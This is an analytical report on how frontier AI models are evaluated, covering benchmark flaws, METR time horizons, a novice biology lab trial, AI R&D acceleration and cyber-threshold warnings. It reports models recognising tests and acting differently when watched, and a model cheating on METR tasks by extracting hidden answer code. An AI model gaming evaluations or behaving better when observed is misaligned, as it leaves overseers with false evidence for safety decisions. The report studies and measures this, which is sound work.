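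These rates include only what a model writes down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of six openly available models and found them in all six. Their detectors were imperfect, with the best scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the model family they followed through training, the signs were present before any fine-tuning, so later safety training can't be the whole cause.

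Whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its results seems to depend on what the test measures. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews studies that found small effects. In one, only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests. Another found that when models openly stated their awareness, it had limited influence on their behaviour. The review also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations.

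The results suggest that test awareness is currently a bigger problem for claims that a model is well behaved than for claims that it is incapable. A model that recognises a test may refrain from breaking a rule, but there is much less evidence that it will pretend it can't write an exploit. That could change, since training may improve both awareness and the skill to act on it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that estimates how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. A developer could use it to replace the tests that models recognise most easily. It wouldn't show how a model that recognised a test would have scored if it hadn't.

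### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

A model can also fail because the test is broken, even when it works at its full ability with a generous budget. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a while the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI had engineers screen the problems in 2024 to remove faulty ones. OpenAI also tracks progress on such tasks as part of its Preparedness Framework, so errors in the benchmark can affect safety decisions.

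In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws:

- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of one particular solution. In one case, a correct answer failed unless it used a function name that the problem never mentioned.
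- 18.8% had tests for features that the problem hadn't asked for.
- 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems. If a model could solve none of them honestly, the highest honest score on the full benchmark would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this slowdown may have reflected the limits of the test rather than those of the models.

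The scores could also be too high. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions, which means it had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. An inflated score is less dangerous than one that is too low when judging that a model is below a threshold, because it makes the model look more capable than it is.

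OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

The best models had still reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if all the broken tasks rejected every answer. Some of those tasks instead accept incomplete solutions because their tests check too little. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Because these errors can push scores in either direction, it's hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

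The remedy is to have people inspect the failures, which works quite well but is slow, since five engineers reviewed each suspect task in the second audit. AI models now help find the faults. But one round of checking isn't enough, because three experts checked each problem in the 2024 screening and still missed most of what the 2026 audit found.

### One scoring choice, three verdicts

A sound test can still give no clear answer if the testers don't know how to score what the model did. METR (2026) had this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

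| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

None of the three ways to score cheating attempts is obviously right. Counting them as failures can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to do the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting flaws in the test. Excluding them removes much of the data on long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

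The choice of method could easily decide a verdict. With the hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, the alert for a capability that doubles every four months would be at about 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls just short of that alert on METR's standard method but is past the threshold on either of the others. The standard method puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

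METR didn't regard any of the numbers as robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This seems reasonable, but it means the independent verdict depended partly on evidence from the company whose model was being tested.

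### Can a failed test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of capability testing can establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much. When a model fails, they say, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its full ability. Better tools, more training or a new way of using the model might turn the failure into a success. The model might also pick up a missing skill from information it encounters while working.

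The evidence on elicitation largely supports those who doubt low scores. Even with 50 million tokens, AISI didn't find the limits of the models it tested on narrow cyber tasks, and nobody can test every scaffold that someone might build next year.

But a developer can make the more modest claim that a skilled team with a given budget, set of tools and amount of time couldn't get the model to do the task. This can be enough for a decision if realistic attackers would have less of all three. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle outdo the people who want to misuse a model, but that current tests fall short, especially when the attacker is a government.

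METR made a bounded claim of this kind about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes and judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. A moderate error in elicitation wouldn't have changed that judgement, because even the top of the range was under six hours.

The budget in a bounded claim has to be large by an attacker's standards, not just a tester's. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If that continued, the model in the example would reach 50% at roughly 650 million tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so an attempt 13 times as large might cost around $130.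 A claim that covers only budgets up to 50 million tokens would offer little reassurance if an attacker could afford the larger attempt.

Bounded claims also go out of date. AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part. The failure therefore showed little about whether it could attack the equipment. McFadyen and colleagues mention that a newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

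A bounded claim can support a decision about misuse when the model is well below the threshold, the score has stopped rising with more effort, and the developer can withdraw access if new evidence appears. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, attackers can keep improving their methods indefinitely, so the original limits on effort no longer apply. The claim is also weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because there is no human attacker to compare the testers with.

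## How much do current models contribute to dangerous research?

Testing a model on its own isn't enough to show how much it adds to what people can already do. In biology, researchers have measured this by having novices work in a laboratory for weeks, some with models and some without. In AI research, they have timed people on tasks and then given models the same tasks, given models unpublished research questions, and used company data to try to work out whether progress has sped up.

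### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a safe stand-in. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

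Participants were given goals but no instructions, so they had to find methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Very few participants in either group did.

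| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant, and because Hong and colleagues made several comparisons, one significant result is modest evidence. There were other signs that the models helped, though. The group with models completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

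Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI lowering the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it is better treated as a rough estimate than as a test of whether models help.

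### Why the result can't rule out a large effect

Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. But only about one person in 17 finished, so a few lucky or unlucky participants could have hidden a real difference.

According to a calculation made after the trial, it had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them.

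A standard formula gives the number of people that a better trial would need. To detect a rise in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part. Such a doubling could matter a great deal. Among 1,000 people making a serious attempt, it would mean 66 more successes.

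The 95% interval for the trial's main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate of 6.6%. The upper end is a success rate of about 17%, so it is unlikely that access to mid-2025 models would have let most novices complete this work in eight weeks.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings (which the rules forbade) and learn to use the models better. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. It isn't clear that this held them back, because people who used the models more didn't do better on the cell-growing task.

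The trial's biggest limitation is its age. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The result is even less suitable for judging a model released more than a year later, especially since SecureBio and Sequitur Research disagree about how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved in biology.

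### Why written plans and finished lab work diverge

Models had a much larger effect on written plans. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of the institute's testing, found that models gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* calls them "almost five times more likely" to succeed, which overstates the effect unless success was very rare in the internet group.

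If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory trial's core sequence by 4.7, as AISI measured for written plans, about 25% of the group with models would have finished, or 19 people instead of four. That is well above 17%, the top of the trial's interval. Mid-2025 models therefore very probably boosted finished work less than AISI's measured boost for written plans.

At first this is puzzling. A person finishes if they have a sound plan and manage to carry it out:

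P(finish) = P(sound plan) × P(carry it out, given a sound plan)

If models triple the first probability and don't change the second, they should triple the number of people who finish. The most likely explanation is that most novices weren't stopped by a lack of written plans. Over eight weeks, people in the internet group could find a method and fix it as they went. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

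Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching and doing, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. A video may teach this better than a written description.

Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but requested the right ones about as often. A trained biologist would have caught more of these mistakes, so the same model might help an expert much more.

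Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. Computers can check DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology software makes fewer such errors. Better text answers may do much less to improve a novice's hands-on skill. The trial's finding about DNA assembly could therefore go out of date well before its finding about practical skill.

Transformer also mentions internal AISI studies in which novices with AI help succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. These results alone don't measure uplift, because some of the novices might have succeeded without AI. In the 2025 trial, five people completed the core sequence without any model.

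### How METR measures time horizons

The standard measure of models' skill at AI research is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how it works:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (This kind of average reduces the influence of a few very slow people.) For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
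3. The model attempts each task six times, and people review the runs that look like cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need.

The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and *b* = 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

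Results varied widely around the average. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's human times also come from professionals who start each task without background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" is what a new hire might do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. For long tasks, most of the times are estimates. In the 228-task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 tasks should take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured a human time for only five of them.

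### How fast are time horizons growing?

The table gives the 50% horizons of some leading models in order of release. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR's January release and predate its March correction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the lower bound for Mythos Preview is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

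| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | none given |

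The estimates become less reliable as models improve. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. It now treats any horizon estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR's January release also includes several doubling times, which differ mainly in the period they cover. The last column shows how long a model family at 12 hours would take to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

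| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 12 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 2 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 11 months |

All three fit the past reasonably well but lead to very different forecasts. The choice between them depends on whether the faster pace since 2024 will last. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. On METR's previous task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, although the models were mostly the same. The longer trends have been steadier. Poleg, who charts METR's later results on his website, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 since 2023.

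Doubling a time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. METR fits its curve on the assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The growth since 2023 started from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes, so some of it was relatively easy to achieve.

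That can't explain the most recent growth, which took place at horizons above 30 minutes. According to Lee, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which is just over four doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. Horizons on these tasks are clearly growing fast, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the true doubling time could be anywhere from about two to five months.

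### Research without an answer key

A computer can score METR's standard tasks, but much of AI research requires deciding which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it, and when to abandon an idea.

METR has started to test this. Its 20 November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

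In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent two real research projects. Each project addressed the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up the answer or have learned it in training. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate funds for computing, and access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

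Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had nevertheless done all the engineering. It repaired its computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The agent's engineering surprised the researchers' colleagues, since nine of the 11 who answered a survey beforehand had expected it to get stuck on technical errors.

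The agent's judgement was much worse than its engineering. Its first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but it dropped them after small, weak experiments. On one project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, although it had 110 hours left, and then argued that no solution of that kind could exist. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It finished both projects with over half its budget for model use unspent.

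The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw similar failures, so the poor results probably weren't due to the original scaffold or to one company's model. The main difference was that this agent spent its $3,000 in about two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased, since they had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. But the scores were so low that bias alone is unlikely to have led reviewers to reject good papers.

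Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at AI companies comes from improving well-defined measures rather than from this kind of research. If most of it does, agents could speed up that progress a great deal without ever writing a good paper.

Agents also have trouble with some goals that a computer can score. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which a person achieves more improvement than an AI agent for the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already made training about 33 times faster. Six models, with up to $10,000 per run, had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while people needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%, a figure METR considers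 very uncertain.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside companies shows the same gap. He cites data from OpenAI and Google suggesting that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. He says the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. The companies reported these figures themselves.

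### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reported both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

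If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people use the time they save to check its work.

Anthropic has a separate test of whether two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate now fit into one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes the test from version 3 of the company's safety policy. Anthropic has since updated its thresholds in this field. In September, it reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, though this finding is also self-reported.

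Two months later, METR published an investigation of Anthropic that points to a faster pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises the investigation as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

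The two findings are closer than they look. If the pace doubled, and AI caused between half and all of the increase, AI alone multiplied the pace by 1.5 to 2. Anthropic could accept nearly all of that range and still say AI had not doubled the pace. But METR's comparison starts from a more recent period. If progress in that period was already faster than the 2018–2024 average, twice that pace is more than Anthropic's test requires. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

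Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted some key findings, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's estimate also draws on a combined index of benchmark scores, which could rise quickly while models improve slowly at the messier work Naam describes. Both he and METR could therefore be partly right.

| Finding | Who produced it | Self-reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D | Anthropic | Yes |
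| AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace | Anthropic | Yes |
| The pace has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI | METR, with access to Anthropic | Partly: outside analysis of company information |
| Models complete much shorter tasks in real work | Naam, from OpenAI and Google data | Yes, as to the data |
| Agents did the engineering but wrote poor papers | Kirgis and colleagues | No |

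### What company records could add

Chan and colleagues explain why benchmarks can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas. They usually test a model alone, though in practice people work with models. Real projects also have unclear goals and slow feedback.

The paper proposes 14 metrics to fill these gaps, most of which only AI companies can collect. The table lists some of the most relevant.

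| Question | What a company could record | Why the record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do researchers hand over their work? | How they divide their time between doing research and directing or checking AI | Priorities may have changed |
| How much AI labour does the company use? | The share of computing power that goes to running models for its own staff | Customer demand also affects the share |
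| Is AI replacing human labour? | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | Larger training runs raise it too |
| Do people still catch mistakes? | Defects in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people reviewed it | Reviewers may miss defects or define them differently |
| Is safety research keeping up? | Productivity gains in safety teams and in other teams | People judge their own productivity poorly |

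No single measure is enough, so Chan and colleagues recommend combining them. For instance, a rise in AI involvement in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising. They also suggest that companies report to governments confidentially, since they may not want competitors to see how they use their computing power.

These records have a serious weakness as a warning because many of them measure automation that has already happened. They can also miss the most important change. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research goes ten times as fast as before. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the automated share rises only to 95%, but research goes twenty times as fast as before. The judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking could be a bottleneck of this kind.

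### Which verdicts rest on strong evidence?

The best evidence about real laboratory work in biology is a trial by Hong and colleagues, in which few novices finished an established procedure. The trial is of almost no use for judging whether models have reached the top thresholds, because those concern novel threats and, in OpenAI's case, help for experts. OpenAI and Anthropic say their best models haven't reached them.

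The most direct way to test whether a model reaches the top biological threshold would be to have experts try to develop a biological threat with its help, but nobody could responsibly run that test. A conclusion that a 2026 model is below the threshold therefore depends on proxy tasks and expert judgement. It may well be correct, but it reflects the lack of a good test more than strong evidence that the model falls short.

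The evidence is better for the claim that models can't yet carry out open-ended AI research on their own. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to real research, with a generous budget and a second model, and results on METR's newer tasks support the same conclusion. The main doubts are the small sample and the age of the models, as both companies have since released stronger ones.

A conclusion that a model is below OpenAI's lower threshold for AI self-improvement is less certain. Chan and colleagues quote the definition, which compares a model's impact to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Agents that can do all the engineering for a research paper seem fairly close to that, even if their papers are bad. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached this threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol had not, but none of the public tests described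 here could distinguish between the two models.

Anthropic has the records that would show whether AI has doubled the pace of research, which is the threshold in the company's test. METR has seen more of these records than the public has. Until outsiders can check the redacted analysis, a claim that Anthropic is below the threshold rests largely on the company's word, and METR's estimate is a reason to doubt that claim.

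## Do tests of weaker models give warning in time?

A main reason to test models that aren't yet dangerous is that the results might show a threshold approaching while there is still time to prepare. Cyber capability is the best field for checking this, because AISI and OpenAI published results for a series of models, from well below OpenAI's thresholds to the highest one. The tests showed early that models were improving fast, but they were a poor guide to when a model would reach the top threshold. The clearest warning came from tests of the dangerous model itself, 27 days before its release.

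### AISI's trend was too slow twice

Over about two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its cyber tests started with simple chat questions and became harder as models improved. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

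AISI measures the speed of progress with its 80% time horizons, under the low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It uses experts' actual times for just over a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates from this method. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

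AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about six months before it announced Mythos Preview. At the November growth rate, the horizon would have reached about 28 minutes by the time of Mythos Preview, and at the February rate about 40. Yet Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend when it came out, so this comparison probably overstates how far the projections fell short.

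AISI never offered the curve as a prediction. Still, the February estimate looked solid because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months no matter which single model was left out. That check can show whether one unusual model is distorting the past trend, but not whether the next model will follow the trend.

AISI was also running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 always succeeded at five of the six long tasks, and also at the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. AISI therefore couldn't tell at what task length the two models would become less reliable, or whether the models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

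Mythos Preview exceeded the earlier trend in cyber capability but hardly changed the one in software engineering. From METR's data, AISI calculates a software doubling time since late 2024 of 4.2 months without the model and 4 months with it, although METR's tasks were also near the limit of what they could measure. A forecast of cyber capability based on general programming skill might well have missed the jump.

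### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The narrow tasks each test one skill. For a more realistic test, AISI uses The Last Ones, its 20-hour, 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

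AISI's test gave a more useful warning because it counted the steps each model completed. If AISI had recorded only whether a model finished the attack, every model up to Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, and the first warning would have come from a model that could do the whole attack. The step count showed that Opus 4.6 could get halfway. But it didn't show how soon a model would finish, which happened about two months later.

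The rise from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much by chance more than a third of the time. The rise from no completions to 3 in 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, is more convincing. AISI concludes that capability can jump between versions of the same model, so a developer that tests only once per release could miss a jump.

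Both simulations are easier than attacks on well-defended companies because they have no active defenders and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It plans to add defences to future simulations, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

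AISI uses its results to help the government prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations. The Mythos Preview results were accompanied by advice to take basic security measures: installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs. These measures are sensible whichever forecast is correct, so the warning could be useful even without a date, provided that organisations acted on it.

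### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

OpenAI's tests gave a clear warning of the first cyber threshold, High. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI judged that model to be below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". Three weeks later, it announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

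OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports that the next coding model didn't reach the High threshold. The one after that, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI treated as High.

| Date | OpenAI's position | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is below High, but models will cross it soon | OpenAI treated a model as High 11 weeks later |
| 10 December 2025 | Any new model could reach High | OpenAI treated a model as High 8 weeks later |
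| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex may be High, so OpenAI treats it as High | OpenAI classified a model as Critical just under 7 months later |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol is High but below Critical | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical for Astra 29 days later |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra may be Critical | OpenAI confirmed it 25 days later |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical | OpenAI released it 2 days later |

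The seven months between High and Critical don't measure how far apart the two levels are, because both thresholds are described in words, with no scale between them. The starting date is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) gives no definitive evidence that the model reached High and presents the classification as a precaution. If models reached High later, they took less than seven months to get from there to Critical.

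The warning for Critical was much less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test for that threshold in which models search widely used, well-protected software for unknown flaws, sometimes for days. GPT-5.6 Sol found promising flaws and got further with one of them than GPT-5.5 had, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was the model's judgement about which findings to pursue.

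An outside test showed even less improvement on the harder challenges. Irregular, an AI security lab, tested the model on flaws in current commercial products. Its success rates on the easy and medium challenges were 11% and 12%, roughly double GPT-5.5's. On the hard ones the rate rose only from 4% to 5%, and on the hardest it stayed at zero. The worst flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found were ones GPT-5.5 had also found, so Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported no new threshold.

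A reader of these results in July could reasonably have thought that Critical was several models away. The card's six main points include a warning that defenders' advantage over attackers might shrink, but no forecast of when a model would reach Critical. The next month, a few days of tests on Astra changed OpenAI's view. OpenAI reports that in later tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

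Astra was already in development when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 29 days between the July card and the August notice don't measure how long the improvement took. Tests of a released model therefore lag behind the company's best model, which outsiders usually can't see.

### What OpenAI did with the notice

OpenAI had about eight weeks between its December announcement and the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. In December, it planned to give trusted users access to stronger cyber capabilities, increase monitoring and have outsiders try to defeat its safeguards. Fortune listed trusted access among the safeguards for the launch. This is a fairly good example of early warning working as intended, because the tests showed a trend, OpenAI prepared for the threshold before any model had clearly reached it, and at least some of the safeguards were ready.

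The second notice was shorter, and OpenAI was already using the model internally. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It extended automatic monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training and testing, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the notice. The safety-buffer calculation had allowed close to that, a month, for a response.

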